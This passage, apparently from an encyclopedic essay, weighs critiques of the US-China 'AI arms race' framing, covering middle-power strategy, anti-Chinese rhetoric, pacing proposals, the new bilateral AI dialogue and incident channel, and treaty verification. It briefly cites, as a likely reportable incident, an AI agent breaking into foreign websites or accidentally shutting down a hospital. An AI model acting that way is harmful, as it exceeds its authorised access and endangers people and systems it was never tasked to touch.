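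The economist Diane Coyle argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) that the arms race metaphor is "actively harmful" for "middle powers" because it makes AI policy seem like a matter of choosing a side. By middle powers she means rich and middle-income countries other than the two superpowers. She recommends that these countries find out where they depend on foreign suppliers, support open models, use government purchases to help domestic companies, and enforce competition law. Vietnam, for example, combines a national technology company and research on local language models with foreign partnerships. She calls it incoherent for Britain to pick AI as a growth industry while signalling that it will go easier on the dominant technology companies.

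*Beyond the Space Race*, an essay from the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, extends the complaint to poorer countries. An AI system trained for Californians may work badly in Cameroon, and a government that thinks only about beating China has little reason to notice the problem.

Allies could answer that nobody is using them. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) calls partners such as Japan a "key advantage" for the United States, but it also says that they share American values and perceptions of threats. Immanuel Kant thought it was wrong to treat people *merely* as means. A customer uses a baker to get bread, but the baker has agreed to the sale. Japan can likewise agree to an alliance, so this reply justifies alliances but not rules that the United States imposes on countries that have not joined its side.

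A different reply is that middle powers have a race of their own. According to an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, they were never going to win the contest to build the best models, but they could lead in adapting AI to their governments and economies. In *Time to Reset* (2026), the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence agrees with that goal but not with calling it a race, saying that Britain's task is diffusion, "not a bronze in someone else's sprint".

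The anthology's contributors disagree about how useful competition is. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, the envoys for the Paris summit, reject the race framing completely and want AI policy to focus on practical results and public benefit, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy. Taro Kono, the former Japanese foreign minister, draws on Japan's experience to warn that middle powers can lose influence by becoming complacent about new technology, which would probably lead a government that took him seriously to move faster.

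### Hostility to Chinese people

In the nineteenth century, many Americans and Europeans feared a "yellow peril", in which East Asians would overrun the West. In 1882 the United States banned most Chinese workers from entering the country. Kerry McInerney, a researcher on AI and race, argues in a 2024 article that rhetoric about the AI arms race revives this fear in a new form, which she calls "yellow techno-peril". Her argument can be put roughly like this:

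1. Race talk presents China as a single hostile force, a civilisation that threatens the West with its technology.
2. Some listeners extend this suspicion to Chinese people in general, including Americans of Chinese descent.
3. It is wrong to spread a description that encourages ethnic hostility when a less harmful one is available.

The second premise has some support. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. Prosecutors charged several scientists of Chinese descent, including the MIT engineer Gang Chen, but later dropped the case against him. The department ended the programme in 2022, after civil rights groups and academics complained that it encouraged bias. However, the programme concerned trade secrets and research funding of all kinds, so it isn't clear how much the AI race contributed. An analysis of rhetoric, such as McInerney's,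 also can't show how many people became more hostile after hearing that rhetoric.

In reply, defenders of racing can distinguish the Chinese government from the Chinese people, many of whom suffer under it. They can also point out that espionage is real. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after confirming a relationship with a businesswoman whom officials suspect of being a Chinese agent and are investigating over possible chip smuggling. These suspicions are unproven, but no government could reasonably ignore them.

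Talk of a Chinese threat isn't always racist. But investigating one person because of evidence is very different from suspecting a whole group, and politicians who say "China" when they mean the Communist Party blur the difference. People who want America to win also have a self-interested reason to be careful, because many researchers at American AI companies were born in China and could leave.

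### The duty to protect citizens

Someone who accepts all four objections might still think that a government must race because it owes its citizens protection from domination by an authoritarian rival. The Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* makes a version of this argument, calling Western leadership in AI a "political and security imperative" because it would keep autocracies such as China from gaining a significant advantage.

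Philip Pettit's philosophical account of domination helps explain why it would be so bad. He argues that people are dominated if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still dominated. If China held a decisive strategic advantage, Americans would be in this position whether or not China ever gave them an order. Preventing this would be worth large sacrifices.

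But an American decisive advantage would count as domination under the same definition. Brazilians and Indians would then live at the mercy of the United States, however kindly it behaved. A defender could plausibly argue that American domination would be milder, because voters and courts restrain American presidents, but Brazilians and Indians would not be among those voters.

There are also limits to what a special duty to protect someone permits. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but she may not push the stranger's child into the fire to save her own. Similarly, a government's duty to its citizens strongly supports defensive measures that endanger nobody else, such as protecting hospitals and power grids from Chinese hackers, but it gives less support to racing, which exposes other countries to a new danger.

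A catastrophe would kill a government's own citizens too. If racing makes Americans less safe, as Katzke and Futerman believe, the duty to protect them is a reason not to race. Given that duty, domination by China would be a very serious harm, but it doesn't follow that speed is the best way to prevent it.

### Three alternatives

Critics have proposed several alternatives to the race framing, and they would lead to quite different policies. The table compares the three main ones.

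| Framing | What governments would do differently | What they would need to know about a rival |
|---|---|---|
| A project with shared benefits | Pay for joint research and give poorer countries access to AI | Very little |
| Competition mixed with cooperation | Keep competing, but exchange safety methods and warn each other of accidents | Whether it reports accidents honestly |
| Agreed limits on pace | Delay or cap the training of the most powerful systems | Whether it is secretly training one |

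Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh favoured framings that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress. *Beyond the Space Race* has a similar aim and cites the internet and GPS as products of global collaboration. GPS is a poor example, because the American armed forces built it and still run it. Although the whole world uses it, China spent heavily on its own system, BeiDou, to avoid depending on GPS. Sharing the benefits of a technology doesn't necessarily end a rivalry over who controls it.

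Harding's position is closer to the mixed framing. In 2024 she said there was "some truth" to the arms race story (The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI*), and in the anthology she calls competition between nations inevitable. She recommends the space race as a better analogy, because diplomacy set rules for that rivalry.

The analogy supports a mixture of competition and cooperation better than it supports an end to racing. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 removed some dangers by banning nuclear weapons in orbit, but the two superpowers kept racing to the Moon, where Americans landed two years later. The treaty's rules may not have lasted well either. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* that the institutions of that time no longer do their job.

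Martha Lane Fox, a British entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, prefers to compare AI with aviation. She thinks flying became so safe because the industry tests every new method and learns from its mistakes, and that talk of "winning" AI distracts from building similar safeguards. Airlines and aircraft makers compete fiercely under common safety standards, so her example shows that rules need not prevent competition. The analogy is imperfect, though, because an AI company can keep a break-in secret for months, while a plane crash leaves wreckage for investigators to examine.

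### Calls for an agreed pace

The idea of slowing down together predates 2026. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI research. *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (2023), a review of a book by Paul Scharre, describes how senators and company heads responded by urging the United States to "step up" its race against China.

In 2026 more of the calls came from inside the industry. In July, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning about extinction. According to The Washington Times (2026), he thought incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made pacing agreements between American companies more realistic, but that the United States was not on track to prevent a global race.

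Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The other two steps need help from governments. American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to delay products, and only governments can negotiate a treaty. But Trump replied to Amodei that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. In Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That week, however, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations.

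Some in Congress want to go much further than Amodei. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who once took out the advertisement about winning the "AI War", published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted it and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Neither measure can easily become law while Trump can veto bills.

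### The dialogue between the United States and China

Competition mixed with cooperation has done better and is now more or less official policy. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

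The American and Chinese governments published almost the same text but gave their dialogue different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The Americans called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Americans also said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the Chinese said "in" November.

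In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But as of 17 November the exchange had not yet happened, and nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes no major breakthrough. By late November neither government appeared to have confirmed that the exchange had taken place.

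In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says that before the channel can be used, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He says a likely case is an AI agent that breaks into foreign websites. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

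Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military actions by itself. Neither government put this in a written statement. The agreement he described goes further than the one Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What a new framing can change without verification

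A convincing change of tone could be enough to bring about cooperation if the AI race is a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, so each also needs some reason to fear being caught cheating.

Inspections don't have to be perfect, though. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country gets 3 if both are careful, 4 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Suppose both agree to be careful, but one cheats and the other starts racing if it finds out. If d is the chance of detection, the cheater can expect 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, which is less than 3 when d is above one-third. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would need to catch at least 78 percent of cheats. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will therefore want much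 better inspections than one that expects a few years of higher profits.

A warning channel needs less verification than a limit on pace, because both sides want to hear about a runaway system, though they may be less willing to report their own. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl accident until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Within months, governments agreed on a treaty requiring early notice of such accidents. AI incidents may be harder to notice from abroad, since investigators can struggle to tell where a cyberattack came from.

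The agreement on military AI is the hardest to check, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target. Both governments have reasons to keep it, since no leader wants a machine to start a war without orders. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations. The agreement is therefore most likely to fail in a war.

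Limits on the pace of AI development could be easier to check if governments choose them with inspection in mind. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, mainly because they couldn't agree on inspections. An AI agreement could similarly cover very large data centres, which are hard to hide, but not software improvements. This would slow progress without stopping it. Some contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and propose new kinds of agreement instead.

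### Whether critics underrate the rivalry

Some critics write as if the contest would fade once people described it better. Coyle suggests the arms race idea has lasted partly because people project the companies' fight for market share onto countries. That is probably right, but the American and Chinese governments also have real conflicts of interest. American officials announced the new chip rule three days before Trump met Xi, and China threatened countermeasures. *Beyond the Space Race* may be right that "you can't win an AI race", but a country could still lose a lot by falling behind, for instance if its rival's models were much better at breaking into its power grid.

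In Al Bayan's *ترامب وشي اتفقا على إبقاء قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري بيد البشر*, Bessent says American laboratories have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Even if he is wrong about that, he also says the agreement on military AI has nothing to do with competition, which shows that officials who firmly believe in a race can accept limits on it.

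The former White House official Chris McGuire is less hopeful. He told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations allow. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up, so both are reluctant to make concessions.

Other critics accept the rivalry as a given and look to middle powers for help. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* concludes that the superpowers have put their own interests first, so middle powers will have to build an international safety system. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, wants these countries to form partnerships in which each contributes what it does best. Most of them have little power over the companies that build the leading models. The Netherlands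 and Japan are exceptions because their companies make machines that advanced chip factories need. So far, however, the two countries have mostly used this power to support American export controls.
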